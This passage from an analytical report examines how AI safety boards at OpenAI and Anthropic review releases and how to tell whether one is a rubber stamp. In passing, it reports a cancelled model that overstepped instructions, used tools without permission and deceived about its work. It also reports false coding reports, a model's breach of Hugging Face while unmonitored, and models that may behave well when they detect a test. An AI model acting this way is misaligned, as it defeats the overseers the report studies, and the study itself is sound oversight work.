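These limits would be a clear case of conditional approval if a safety board had demanded them. But they could equally have been management's own plan, since OpenAI already ran a program of this kind for earlier models.

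### Who approved Astra

The system card contains one sentence about who approved the release. An internal report on the safeguards "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that they were sufficient. The card doesn't mention the SSC.

The card has nearly identical sentences about two later launches that month, the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and the personal agents called dots on 29 September. The SAG also recommended treating Sol and Luna as below the Critical level. OpenAI thus recorded a favorable recommendation from the SAG for each of three launches in less than four weeks.

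These records confirm that the SAG was still reviewing releases, but they show little about its influence. They don't show whether it first asked for more tests or stronger protections, whether any member disagreed, or which executive made the final decision. The card would contain the same sentence whether the SAG had forced major changes or none at all.

The SSC's absence from the card is weak evidence that it was not involved. The committee probably heard about Astra in its usual briefing on major releases. But the card does not show whether the committee approved the launch, asked for a delay or simply listened.

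### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Twenty-five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the new model in October and might have announced it at a developer conference the next day, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

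Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond what people had asked it to do, including by using outside tools and services without permission, and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both problems, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

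It is hard to tell how bad these results were, because Gangwar's summary gives no figures. OpenAI had published figures on similar problems for the two previous models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm or overstepped in simulated office work, without special instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gave false reports about coding work | about four times Astra's rate | not given here |

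GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than GPT-6 Astra on every test but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. If so, OpenAI had raised its standard, perhaps because a model that works longer without supervision can do more damage. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than both, almost any competent review would have stopped it.

It is also unclear who stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but the reports don't say whether she made it, recommended it to executives or was speaking for a committee. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and when it ships them to users. Her statement leaves open whether OpenAI's staff continued to use the model.

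The cancellation is still the best evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a finished model close to launch. Management may have acted because it agreed with the researchers, or because it expected the SAG or the SSC to object (an anticipation effect). Gangwar also points out that OpenAI could release the model later, which would make the cancellation a delay.

### Anthropic's decision not to slow down

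In August 2026, Anthropic held that its safeguards made a slowdown like OpenAI's unnecessary. It had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that promise in February 2026. In the new policy, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic warned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

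Anthropic may have had better security than OpenAI, in which case copying OpenAI's pause would have achieved little. The Hugging Face incident also involved OpenAI's models and infrastructure. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so had a strong financial reason to conclude that it need not pause, and the argument about competitors could justify going ahead with almost any model.

For oversight, it matters most whether anyone outside management examined the claim. An outside review requested by Anthropic's trust would be a natural way to test whether the company's safeguards were as good as the company believed. A decision to go ahead is even harder to study than a delay, because it leaves no missed date or restricted product to explain.

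### A test in India that skipped the safety board

Oversight bodies can also fail because a company doesn't consult them. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of their most powerful models. Late that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with a small group of users in India, without the board's approval.

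The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that an early version of the model had produced some of the results and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

OpenAI's directors had discovered the problem largely by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had brought it up in the meeting.

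Hagey also reports that around the same time, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The Deployment Safety Board's refusal rate would have shown none of this, because nobody asked the board to rule on the Indian test. The directors above it were not much better placed, since they relied on the executives to tell them when a review had not happened. Toner's request for documents worked because she knew of a specific claim to check.

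### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used a board's strongest power over management. Four of its six directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company the same day.

The board's decision to fire Altman lasted less than a week. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. By 22 November, OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

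The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. They gave way because the company might have collapsed otherwise. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a planned sale of their shares was at risk. Directors in the Chinese studies faced different pressures, mostly over their own seats, fees and reputations. OpenAI's directors were unpaid and ready to oppose the chief executive, but they had not secured the support of the people who could make their decision unworkable.

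The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for a committee of the new board, found that the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between him and the directors. The firm found that the board had not been motivated by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. Treating this as a safety board trying to stop a dangerous model would therefore be misleading. The firm also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024.

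Toner gave a somewhat different account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures, which made it nearly impossible for the board to know how well they were working.

The two accounts may both be true. The directors may not have thought any particular product was too dangerous, but still believed they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them if one was. Outsiders can't check this properly because OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The review also took place under a board that had taken over after Altman's return, although an outside law firm conducted it.

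This episode might make a later board more cautious about opposing management. Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so staff would be less likely to revolt over it. Still, a committee that wants to stop an important launch has to consider whether employees and investors would accept the decision.

### Three safety researchers dismissed

OpenAI's oversight bodies depend on staff to find and report problems. In October 2026, the company dismissed three of the people who did this work, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

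The three disputed this in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He and his colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was making up the rules as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Korbak also reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

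Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a joint commitment to keep models easy to monitor. He says he did this in discussion with OpenAI's board members and top executives, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

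The three also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They had heard a rumor that a board-level memo had been shared, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the letter gives only one side. Companies have legitimate reasons to control what employees share, especially about security weaknesses. Even by the researchers' account, OpenAI did not dismiss them for trying to stop a release, so this is not a clear example of punishment for dissent.

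The effect on other staff could still be serious. Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and that nobody could tell where the limits now lay if conduct that had been normal a month earlier could lead to dismissal. A researcher who has to guess what is allowed may avoid contacting an outside evaluator or leave a worrying result out of an email. The SSC would then receive less information, even if no executive had decided to withhold it.

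The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to stop any development that would make models even harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Embedded assessments followed in November, but OpenAI had promised them before the dismissals, so they don't show that the letter had any effect.

### How many stops came from a board

The five cases have different reasons behind them, and in none is a board-level decision on record.

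| Model held back | Stated reason | Who decided, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Altman announced it; unclear who asked for it |
| Anthropic's Mythos, April 2026 | Cyberattack ability | Anthropic; no board role reported |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Cyberattack ability and the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI; the SAG later recommended release |
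| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding instructions and deception | OpenAI; researchers raised the concerns |

Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had made two formal requests for a delay, but he did not say which releases they concerned. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the slowing of Astra in August both came later, so neither request can have been about them. Of the five cases, only the open-weight model fits well. Unless both requests concerned that model, at least one was about a release whose delay outsiders have not connected to the committee.

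If both requests led to delays, the SSC was behind roughly 20 to 33 percent of known stops. Its share is two of seven (29 percent) if the requests concerned two other releases, two of six (33 percent) if one concerned the open-weight model, and one of five (20 percent) if both did.

The true share could be as high as four of six if the SSC also acted privately in August and September to slow Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. It could also be lower, since companies probably drop or delay many models without telling anyone, and most of those decisions may never reach a board. Every stop that can be credited to a board-level body is known from Kolter's testimony about OpenAI. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic's board or trust has ever held back a model.

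## What the corporate evidence predicts for AI safety boards

AI companies have disclosed so few decisions by their safety boards that any forecast has to rest mostly on research into other companies. The inference goes like this:

1. In ordinary companies, certain features make overseers more or less likely to oppose management.
2. The causes are not peculiar to the companies that researchers studied.
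3. AI safety boards have some of these features and lack others.
4. Therefore we can predict, at least roughly, how AI safety boards will behave.

### How firm the corporate findings are

Predicting how AI safety boards will behave from corporate evidence requires evidence of cause and effect, because a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another. Four findings come close to providing it: first-term Chinese directors are reluctant to dissent, directors dissent more after a colleague is penalized, the proxy adviser ISS affects pay votes, and British buyers made better deals when they needed a shareholder vote.

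The evidence about gratitude is weaker, since quarrels could explain why dissent clusters around departures. The idea that executives tell a strict board less comes mainly from a model. Predictions based on fear of losing a seat, personal penalties, independent advice or binding votes are therefore better supported than those based on gratitude or on executives withholding information.

### Evidence from China and Israel

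Most of the data on individual directors' votes come from Chinese listed companies, and the most detailed minutes come from state-controlled Israeli companies. Ma and Khanna warn that China's peculiarities make it hard to apply their results elsewhere. In state-owned companies, for example, the Communist Party regularly moves board chairs from one company to another, so directors may be thinking about more than the board they sit on. Ma and Khanna especially wanted researchers to look next at startups and nonprofits, which resemble the AI companies more closely.

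The direction of an effect can carry over to AI companies even if its size doesn't. Outright refusals were about 40 times as common on the Israeli boards as in the Chinese count, so neither rate is a sound assumption for an AI company. But directors with ties to management also seem to be more lenient with it in the United States, where boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to dismiss a failing chief executive. Since the pattern appears under two very different legal systems, neither system probably explains it.

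### Harm to people who have no vote

Shareholders who approve a bad takeover lose their own money, whereas a dangerous model could hurt people who have never dealt with the company that made it. This difference weakens the comparison with shareholder votes more than the comparison with directors, who mostly vote on other people's money. A director who fears losing a seat has the same reason to keep quiet no matter who the decision would hurt.

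The law can also stop ordinary directors from protecting outsiders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's takeover offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control the platform, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse, but the people a model harms still can't vote them out. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

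Shareholders can also sell their shares. In China, companies' share prices fell by 1 to 2.6 percent when a director's dissent became public, which gave management a reason to avoid public dissent. The public can't sell its exposure to a dangerous model, and a confidential dissent won't affect a share price. People who are stuck with a risk have more reason to fight it than shareholders who can sell, but they need someone to act for them, such as a regulator. Safety boards therefore probably face less outside pressure than corporate boards do.

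### Safety evidence is harder to judge

A director who doubts a company's accounts can call in an auditor, who works to published standards. Standards for testing AI models are less settled, and a model may behave well because it detects signs of a test. Because of this second problem, Apollo Research could conclude little from Astra's low rates of bad behavior.

This difficulty probably strengthens the corporate findings. Investors who do no research of their own tend to follow whoever has done some, and a committee that can't interpret a safety test will likewise follow management or an outside evaluator, whichever it hears from. When the evidence is unclear, members can also easily ask for another test, because they can do so without accusing anyone. Safety boards are therefore likely to oppose management more through delays and questions, and less through flat refusals, than ordinary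 boards do. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee fits this pattern.

### Competition between AI companies

A member of a safety board may think that refusing a release is pointless if a rival will release something similar. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that oversight at one or two AI companies would do little good, because the others would "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the first companies gave up. Anthropic has taken a similar view of slowing down. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), it suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement.

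Ordinary companies face this problem too. When British buyers that needed a shareholder vote withdrew from a takeover, a rival with a higher offer usually got the target, and most of those rivals didn't need a vote. The votes still restrained the buyers' managers. But a buyer's shareholders save money when a rival overpays instead, while the public gains much less from one company's restraint if another releases an equally dangerous model.

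Racing between AI companies should therefore make their safety boards less willing to refuse management than the corporate evidence alone implies. A rule that bound every company would help. Fan and Nguyen, who examined governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that the law require a board-level AI safety committee.

### What is known about the AI bodies

We can only partly test whether AI safety boards have the relevant features. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) compare with ordinary boards as follows.

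| Feature | Effect in companies | SSC | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's influence over seats | Less opposition | Nearly all directors joined under Altman | Trustees choose their successors |
| Independent evidence | More opposition when the evidence is bad | Mostly company briefings | Can request outside reviews |
| Binding power | Management adjusts beforehand | Can halt a release | Must approve some risk reports |
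| Penalties for approving harm | More dissent | No known case | No known case |
| A powerful outside backer | Dissent has more effect | California Attorney General | None with a clear role in releases |

Outsiders don't know how long the SSC's members expect to serve, who proposed them or how they vote. These gaps matter most for predictions about individual dissent.

### Six predictions

In the next table, high confidence means a probability of at least 80 percent, moderate means about 65 percent, and low means only slightly above 50 percent. These rough judgements take into account the differences between AI companies and other companies.

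| Prediction | Supporting finding | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety boards will veto fewer than 5 percent of the releases they review | Ordinary boards refuse less than 1 percent of proposals outright | High | Four or more vetoes in 30 reviews |
| Staff or executives will start most delays and cancellations | British managers improved their deals before the vote | High | A full record in which board-level bodies started at least half |
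| Boards that rely on management's tests will oppose it less than boards with their own evaluators | ISS's advice moved votes by 25 points | Moderate | Similar rates of delays and conditions at both kinds of board |
| Penalties for approving harmful releases will increase dissent | Dissent nearly tripled among Chinese directors who saw a colleague penalized | Moderate | No increase at several companies after such penalties |
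| Publishing votes will increase dissent | Well-known Chinese directors dissented more | Low | The same amount of dissent, or less, after publication |
| Dissent will cluster around departures and changes of leadership | 27 percent of Chinese dissent fell in 4 percent of directors' tenure | Low | At most one of 20 dissents in the 60 days before a departure |

Vetoes may be somewhat more common at AI safety boards than at ordinary boards, probably because a major release is more contentious than a lease or the minutes of the last meeting. If the SSC had reviewed 20 releases when Kolter testified, a board that refused or changed 2.5 percent of proposals would have had only about a 9 percent chance of opposing two or more. Even so, four vetoes in 30 reviews would be surprising, since at a 2.5 percent rate that would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

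The known AI cases fit the prediction that most stops begin with staff or executives, but the true share may be lower than these cases suggest. An executive who cancels a launch can explain it to reporters, whereas a confidential committee that asks for three more weeks may leave no public trace.

It is uncertain whether publishing votes would lead to more no votes, because disclosure lets directors build a reputation by objecting but also encourages boards to settle objections before the vote. In Shenzhen, making shareholder votes more visible changed what reached the board's agenda but not how directors voted. Publication could therefore make a safety board more influential without increasing the number of no votes.

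One committee would produce too little dissent to test the predictions about individual members. Chinese independent directors dissented in about 0.27 percent of the quarters they served. At that rate, a committee of five would produce about one dissent every 19 years, or one every seven years after its members had seen a colleague penalized. Researchers would need to pool votes from many companies.

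### OpenAI's committee

The corporate evidence predicts that the SSC will ask many questions, occasionally cause a delay and hardly ever veto anything. Only one director from before November 2023 stayed after Altman's return, so nearly all current directors are co-opted, as Coles and colleagues define the term. Most also oversee the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

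If the committee ever splits over a release, Kolter and Christiano will probably be the ones who want to wait, because neither sits on the commercial company's board and both have reputations to protect among researchers elsewhere. A vote in which they backed the launch and the directors who sit on two boards opposed it would count against this prediction. But reputation can influence members only if other people learn what they did, and the committee's votes are secret.

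If the SSC formally halted a release, OpenAI would probably obey, at least at first. In China, a director's dissent had more effect when the director's backer could oppose the deal. California could similarly back the SSC by asking a court to enforce OpenAI's agreement. Executives therefore have good reason to negotiate with the committee early, which would keep formal halts rare.

### Anthropic's trust

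Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead with a model, and the trust has no vote. But the board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose (*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma, 2026).

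Whether the trust must approve a report depends on which argument management chooses to make. American buyers avoided shareholder votes by paying for takeovers partly in cash. Similarly, Anthropic's management could avoid a trust vote by basing its case on the quality of its safeguards, the kind of reason it gave in August 2026 when it declined to slow down. The safeguards may well be good, but the trust would not get to vote on that. The corporate evidence suggests that the trust will seldom receive a report that needs its approval, and that it will approve nearly all of those it does receive. If the trust received several such reports within two years, that would be evidence against the first part of this prediction. If it refused one or two, that would be evidence against the second.

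Trustees don't owe their seats to management, so they should be freer than most directors to oppose it. But they serve one-year terms and elect one another. Chinese directors who needed the company's goodwill to be reappointed dissented less, and trustees may be just as reluctant to oppose their colleagues. Open splits within the trust therefore seem unlikely.

The trust's designers also gave stockholders a way to overrule it. Originally, a large enough stockholder majority could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. Since the listing, the founders and employees together may hold a similar power. Trustees who know they could be overruled have a reason to avoid a confrontation.

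Outside shareholders can do little about a passive trust. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement in court, they must hold at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company also have enforcement rights, but they are the least likely to object that the trust is too passive.

### Experts with a day, or laypeople with a month

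Information may matter more than expertise. A committee of intelligent laypeople with a month and their own evaluators may judge a release better than a committee of leading AI safety researchers who learn of it a day ahead and see only management's summary.

Suppose a committee of experts relies on management's summaries, while a committee of laypeople has its own evaluators. Each committee reviews 20 releases, of which four are unsafe. Management's summaries reveal the problem in only one of the four. The experts have a 90 percent chance of recognizing it and objecting, so they stop 0.9 unsafe releases on average. The evaluators find the problem in three of the four, and the laypeople act on each warning 70 percent of the time, so they stop 2.1 on average, more than twice as many. The experts would do better only if the evaluators found the problem in at most one of the four.

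The voting rule could keep the experts from being rushed. If a release needs their approval, rather than just giving them a right to object, they can decline to decide overnight.

The lay committee would depend heavily on its evaluators, much as small investors depend on ISS, so whoever chose the evaluators would have much of the power. The committee would also struggle when the evaluators couldn't reach a conclusion. Experts might at least know whether an unclear result was a reason to wait.

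The lay committee would probably oppose management more, but its votes might not show this. In a month, the evaluators could tell management about a problem and management could fix it. Both committees might then approve all 20 releases, the lay committee because management had already fixed the unsafe ones and the other because it had seen too little.

### The decision that didn't last

OpenAI's board opposed management in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. The dismissal alone can be reconciled with the corporate evidence, since the Israeli companies also changed chief executives fairly often. Warther's model explains how a board can move suddenly from apparent agreement to revolt, and the finding that dissenters lose their seats fits the departure of three of the four directors who voted against Altman.

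It is harder to explain why the OpenAI board's majority won the vote and then lost within a week. Most voting studies stop at the result. Some follow what companies did afterwards, but mainly when management could lawfully ignore the vote, as with advisory votes on pay, whereas the OpenAI board's decision was binding.

The Chinese evidence that dissent works better with a powerful backer comes closest to fitting the OpenAI case. OpenAI's directors had no powerful backer, and most employees and the largest investor opposed them. This helps explain why their decision was reversed, but the voting studies alone would not have predicted the reversal.

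Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2023 that AI companies need so much money from investors that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir similarly argue that directors appointed to protect the public usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, so their influence is largely symbolic. Fried and Reiter, who quote both, summarize the worry as overseers doing too little. In November 2026, Frazier and Tallarita discussed what would make safety precautions last when they conflict starkly with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

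Fried and Reiter add that such overseers can do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentives that keep them to their mission. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it gave a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, the power to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the license to sell the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

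Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in the same way. Its dismissal of Altman nearly destroyed the company, he returned, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start potential competitors. The comparison depends partly on the directors' motives. Fried and Reiter believe the board dismissed Altman at least partly because of OpenAI's safety mission, but WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety did not motivate the decision.

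Fried and Reiter describe both boards as fully insulated because investors had no formal way to remove the members. The directors were free to decide, but Unilever got around one board's decision within about a year, and employees and investors forced the other board to back down within days. A kill switch may therefore matter less than Fried and Reiter suggest, since people with enough money or indispensable skills can defeat a board even without one.

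This suggests a seventh prediction, held with moderate confidence, that short delays will usually hold but an open-ended stop on a company's most important model, against the chief executive's wishes, usually won't. A three-week delay threatens few jobs and little revenue, while a long one could endanger a company's funding. For instance, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The prediction would be in serious doubt if board-level bodies at two or more companies each kept a flagship model off the market for six months over the chief executive's objection, and their members kept their seats.

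## Indicators that a safety board is a rubber stamp

How often a safety board refuses management is weak evidence of whether it is a rubber stamp, so the eleven indicators below measure other things. Each can be misleading on its own, because a good board may score badly for innocent reasons and a company can improve most scores without improving the board.

| Indicator | Exact measure | Who holds the data | Can outsiders see it now? |
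|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after review | Share of submitted releases that management changed, delayed or withdrew before a final decision | Committee secretary | No |
| Options | Share of proposals with at least two workable options | Committee secretary | No |
| Requests for evidence | Share of reviews with a written request, and share of requests that management answered before the decision | Committee secretary | No |
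| Time to decide | Median days from the last important test result to the decision | Committee secretary and testers | Rarely |
| Outside evidence | Share of reviews in which members saw a full assessment by people who don't report to management | Committee and evaluators | Partly |
| Members chosen under the current chief executive | Their share of all members | Company | Yes |
| Empty seats | Share of seat-months without a member, and any majority lost as a result | Company | Mostly |
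| Dissent | Share of decisions with a vote against, abstention or reservation, and how many of these the company published | Committee secretary | Only if published |
| Fate of objectors | Share who lost their seat, job or access within a year, minus the share among similar colleagues | Personnel department | Only disputes that become public |
| Exempt deployments | Share of new-model deployments, inside or outside the company, that the committee did not review first | Release and engineering staff | No |
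| Loosened rules | Number of requirements weakened in the six months before the release of a model that would have failed them | Company | Partly |

### What happens to a proposal

The most useful indicator is probably the share of releases that management changes, delays or withdraws after submitting them, because it comes closest to measuring the committee's effect on the company's actions. At the Israeli companies, boards partly overruled the chief executive more often than they refused outright. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's review of safety practices at nine AI companies. A secretary could easily count the reversals and the required revisions.

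A good committee may score badly if management consults it early and then submits a plan the committee already likes. A company could raise the score by submitting plans with an obvious flaw for the committee to remove. Comparing each submission with management's earlier drafts would help detect both problems.

The share of proposals with more than one option matters because a committee can't choose between plans if it sees only one, and the Israeli boards nearly always saw only one. For a new model, a second option might be to release it only to vetted users. A minor update may need only one plan. A company could inflate the share by adding alternatives that nobody would choose, so the secretary should also record how often the committee picks an option other than the one management prefers.

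Requests for further evidence show that members are looking for problems. The Israeli boards made these requests far more often on audit items, which resemble safety reviews, than on ordinary business. A board may make few requests because the papers it received were thorough. Members can inflate the number of requests by asking trivial questions, and management can inflate it by leaving out a routine result and supplying it on request. It also matters whether the board received the answer before it made its decision.

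### Time and evidence

Members need time to study the results. Italian directors generally received their papers shortly before the meeting, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could send an ethics board information late or bury the important parts in long documents. OpenAI explained when it updated its framework that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on its protections. The dates of those reports and of the SAG's recommendation would show how long the group had to review them. For the SSC, one would also need the date of its briefing.

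Two days may be enough to review the results if the board members followed the tests as they ran. The review period should be counted from when the board receives the last important result. Otherwise, a company could make the period look longer by sending most of the results early and the worrying one on the last day.

Outside evidence matters because board members who can't judge a proposal themselves tend to follow whoever has studied it, as many investors follow the proxy adviser ISS. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the people who develop a model often evaluate it too, and may play down worrying results because they want to release it quickly.

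It can be hard to establish even who produces management's evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A company may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model away from outsiders, and few evaluators are qualified to test one. But it could choose a lenient evaluator or set a narrow task. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limit the independence of external testing, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its survey, the institute asks companies whether evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. A safety committee could ask its own evaluators the same questions.

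### Members and empty seats

Coles and colleagues found that American boards with more co-opted directors (those appointed after the chief executive took office) were more lenient with chief executives. But if a company creates a safety committee under its current chief executive, every member counts as co-opted, however independent they are. A company could also lower its share of co-opted members by keeping a loyal member appointed under an earlier chief executive. Outsiders would learn more if they also knew who had proposed each member.

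Even one empty seat can change who holds a majority on a board. The 2026 vacancy on Anthropic's board came to about 6 percent of the seat-months in a year, but the trust's directors lost their majority because of it, so the indicator counts lost majorities separately. A vacancy may only reflect a careful search. A company could also improve its score by appointing a placeholder or abolishing the seat.

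### Dissent and what happens to objectors

Dissent is rare even on ordinary boards, so a few years without any would be weak evidence that a safety board is a rubber stamp. Members may also have raised objections and had the proposal improved before the vote. A company can hide disagreement by leaving abstentions and reservations out of the minutes, or make the board look independent by tolerating one dissenter who is always outvoted.

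What happens to objectors affects whether others object. Chinese directors who dissented were more likely than their colleagues to leave early. For a safety board, this indicator should track what happens to staff who raise formal objections as well as to dissenting board members, because the board depends on staff for information.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute lists an OpenAI executive whom the company fired in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The institute also lists a Google employee who said the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a London employment tribunal dismissed all three of her claims. Comparing what happens to objectors and to similar colleagues would provide better evidence than any single dispute, though collecting enough cases could take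 years.

A company could leave objectors in their jobs but stop inviting them to meetings, so the measure includes loss of access. The company could also stop former staff from talking. Meta obtained an arbitration order that bars a former director of public policy from promoting her memoir, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

### Exemptions and changes to the rules

A committee can't stop a deployment it never reviews, such as Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India. Internal use is even harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests related to internal use, and it said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

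A model can do harm before it is released. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company could count exemptions at each stage.

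Some exemptions are sensible, since a committee that reviewed every small update would have no time for major releases. But a company could avoid a review by calling a new model an update or its deployment a test.

Companies can also change the standard a model has to meet. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

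The timing of a change to a company's safety rules can be a warning sign, but it proves little without the details. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, shortly after finding that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. But OpenAI was also making its monitoring stricter, and most of the framework dated from December 2023, so the rules may simply have been out of date. Determining whether OpenAI loosened anything would require comparing the old and new requirements one by one.

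A company could hide a convenient change by making it a year before it is needed, or write rules so vague that no model clearly fails them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies' danger thresholds are rarely quantitative.

### Two committees with the same refusal rate

Alder and Birch are invented companies, each with a five-seat safety committee. Over two years, each committee reviews 20 releases and refuses one, a refusal rate of 5 percent. The next table shows a warning for each score on the wrong side of a threshold.

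| Indicator | Warning line | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after review | Below 10% | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%): warning |
| Options | Below 20% | 3 of 20 (15%): warning | 0 of 20: warning |
| Requests for evidence | Below 20% of reviews | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%): warning |
| Time to decide | Under 7 days | 12 days | 2 days: warning |
| Outside evidence | Below 50% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%): warning |
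| Members chosen under the current chief executive | Above 50% | 3 of 5 (60%): warning | 3 of 5 (60%): warning |
| Empty seats | Above 10%, or a lost majority | 18 of 120 seat-months (15%): warning | None |
| Dissent | None recorded, or none published | None recorded: warning | 2 of 20, both published |
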